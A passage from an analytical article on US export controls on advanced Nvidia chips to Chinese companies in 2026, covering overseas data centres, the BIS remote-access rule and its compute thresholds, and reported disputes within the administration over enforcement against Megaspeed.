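Even so, any one of the first four could match or exceed the licensed sales. "Hundreds of thousands" presumably means at least 200,000 chips, while Nvidia's licensed sales would come to no more than about 132,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Many of the chips abroad were also faster. If Oracle's 100,000 chips were standard Blackwell B200s, their computing power in H200s would be:

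100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 228,000

That would be more than the 150,000 H200s BIS had approved for Tencent in China, and Tencent would not need Beijing's import approval to use it. The report does not identify the chip or give the number Oracle had already installed, so this only indicates the possible size.

These figures make it harder to believe that Chinese companies had lost interest in American chips. They may still have wanted the H200 less because they could get Blackwell chips elsewhere. In that case, Lutnick would be partly right that China did not take up the offer, but wrong about what the weak response meant.

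But foreign data centres did not meet all of the demand. Server prices in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, while Chinese companies were also renting computing power abroad. A company with plenty of Blackwell chips in Malaysia could still want H200s in China to serve users there, or as a reserve in case Washington cut off its access to the chips abroad.

Renting computing power abroad also keeps Chinese engineers writing software for CUDA, as Lutnick had hoped chip sales would. That probably works against Beijing, which was holding back H200s at home partly to get developers to move off CUDA.

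### The guidance of 31 May

BIS first dealt with Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, publishing guidance on 31 May 2026 that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company operates. According to Tolomia, an anonymous paper had circulated in Washington before then, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

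BIS described the guidance as clarifying a requirement in place since 2023, and some evidence supports this. The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), explicitly included Chinese companies' foreign operations in its presumption of denial, which would make little sense if nobody needed a licence to supply them. Nvidia also told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter.

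Still, a letter to Nvidia would not necessarily have reached every server maker and distributor that handles its chips. If the source's figure of hundreds of thousands is even roughly right, many sellers either misunderstood the rule or expected BIS not to enforce it.

The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had, and it did not restrict renting. A Chinese company that could no longer buy Blackwell chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

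### Remote access in Congress

A bill to control renting was already before Congress. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He argued that controls on shipping chips were of limited use when China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

The bill would extend the 2018 export control law to remote access. BIS could then regulate the service a data centre provides, even if no chip is transferred. That would give BIS a firmer legal basis than the one it used in November, when it issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate.

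### When renting needs a licence

The November rule still applies to the movement of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to some foreign data centres. The sender needs one if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is very likely.

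"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, Morrison Foerster explains. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

For B200s, the limit is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. By the rough calculation used earlier, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 760 H200s would take about seven and a half months. The limit therefore allows university research or a small company's product, but not a serious attempt to compete with the best American models.

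The total covers both single sites and groups of data centres that work together as one system. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, would then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

BIS will judge applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on Chinese companies buying the same chips abroad, where it still presumes it will refuse. The difference may be deliberate, because a data centre that rents out its chips can cut off a customer.

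An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. It will be hard to police because the same chips can train a recommender system or a large language model.

The other main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Exporters don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and they report the shipments. So Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply. Microsoft would still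 need a licence under the data-centre test if it planned to rent a significant amount of the computing power to a Chinese company.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. That gives Malaysia and Singapore a strong reason to be seen investigating.

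### When the rule takes effect

The Associated Press reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, but Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain the new licences.

According to the Federal Register text, the rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, and since then anyone sending chips to a data centre that falls under the test has needed a licence first. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before that date have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster also describes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

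A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is an odd penalty for breaking a licence requirement, and it suggests that BIS was not sure it could order a foreign company to stop serving a customer. Most data centres will want the next generation of chips, though one that already has all it needs might not care much about future supplies. BIS also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Given the opinions of 2009 and 2014, data-centre companies have a good argument that they were following BIS's own advice.

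It is too early to know how much computing power the rule will take away from Chinese companies. Existing customers still have access for now, and BIS could approve many of the applications. If BIS is strict, those companies will need more chips at home, which should raise demand in China for the H200, though Nvidia has stopped supplying it.

### Who delayed enforcement

Most of the administration's other senior officials seem to have wanted to act sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

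Two days earlier, Caputo and Curi had reported for Axios that Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on 5 November) and that Lutnick and Kessler had held it up. They cited six sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. A classified memo about Huang's ties to the Megaspeed executive also reached the president and other officials in May.

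By this account, senior officials pressed Lutnick over Megaspeed at a meeting on 5 November, and he said he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", but the others disagreed and Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the meeting and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. Bessent said only that officials do not repeat conversations from the Situation Room, where the meeting took place.

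The sources were anonymous, and at least some seem to have sided with Bessent. But Bessent confirmed the disagreement over Megaspeed on television, and Trump came close to confirming the delay on 16 November, when he acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said, according to the Associated Press.

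That seems inconsistent with a subordinate having defied Trump's orders three times. One of Axios' sources said Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to change his mind about the controls. Trump may therefore have been willing to reconsider his approvals, which would make him partly responsible for the delay.

Bessent's remark about the pen is also a slight simplification. A committee from several departments decides which companies go on the Entity List. State and Defense have seats, as does the Treasury where appropriate, and BIS's regulations allow a majority to add a company, so those three could in principle have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which gives it many ways to delay a listing.

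The evidence fits Lutnick's stated concern about trade. Faisal notes that Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List was the first since October 2025, the month of the Busan truce. The administration had also held off listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek. China has since threatened countermeasures over the November rule, but it went ahead with the Shenzhen summit, and the trade war has not resumed.

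Other reports are harder to explain as caution about the truce. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. When officials approached Oracle about cancelling its deal with Tencent, Kessler reportedly said that Lutnick had concerns about it. Lutnick reportedly said he didn't understand the rush.

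The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, so the wording also suggests that the department was reluctant to take responsibility for the rule, though the Treasury may equally have wanted the credit.

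### Lutnick's family firm

Lutnick ran the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald for decades before handing it to his sons, and critics ask whether its business influenced him. Cantor held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock around the time Trump nominated Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). An investment bank can hold shares for trading or on behalf of clients, so that figure does not show how much the family stood to gain if Nvidia did well.

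The New York Times, as summarised by Stanciuc, found a more direct connection to chip renting. Cantor has worked with data-centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients. One of them is Bitdeer, a Singaporean company building a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor that may serve Tencent. In 2026 Cantor was a sales agent for Bitdeer's offering of up to $1 billion in new shares. Tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies could hurt such businesses, so Lutnick's family firm had clients with an interest in the policy he was responsible for. This is a reason to ask him about it, but not evidence that he delayed the rules to help them.

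### What this means for his September remarks

If Axios' account is right, Trump had already approved action against diversion twice by the time Lutnick spoke in Chapel Hill on 2 September. Lutnick was opposing looser controls in public while resisting tighter enforcement in private. These positions are consistent because he wanted to avoid a fight with Beijing and saw no point in offering it more. His reply to Axios at the same press conference, "No, the opposite", fits this.

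But the policy he was content to leave alone was looser than his public statements suggested. He told the Senate in April that China was not getting the best chips. That may have been true of customers inside China, but Chinese companies were using Blackwell chips in other countries, and in some cases apparently buying them there. Washington's refusal to offer Blackwell in China therefore hurt them less, as long as the other routes stayed open.

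Lutnick has agreed to testify alongside Huang before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.
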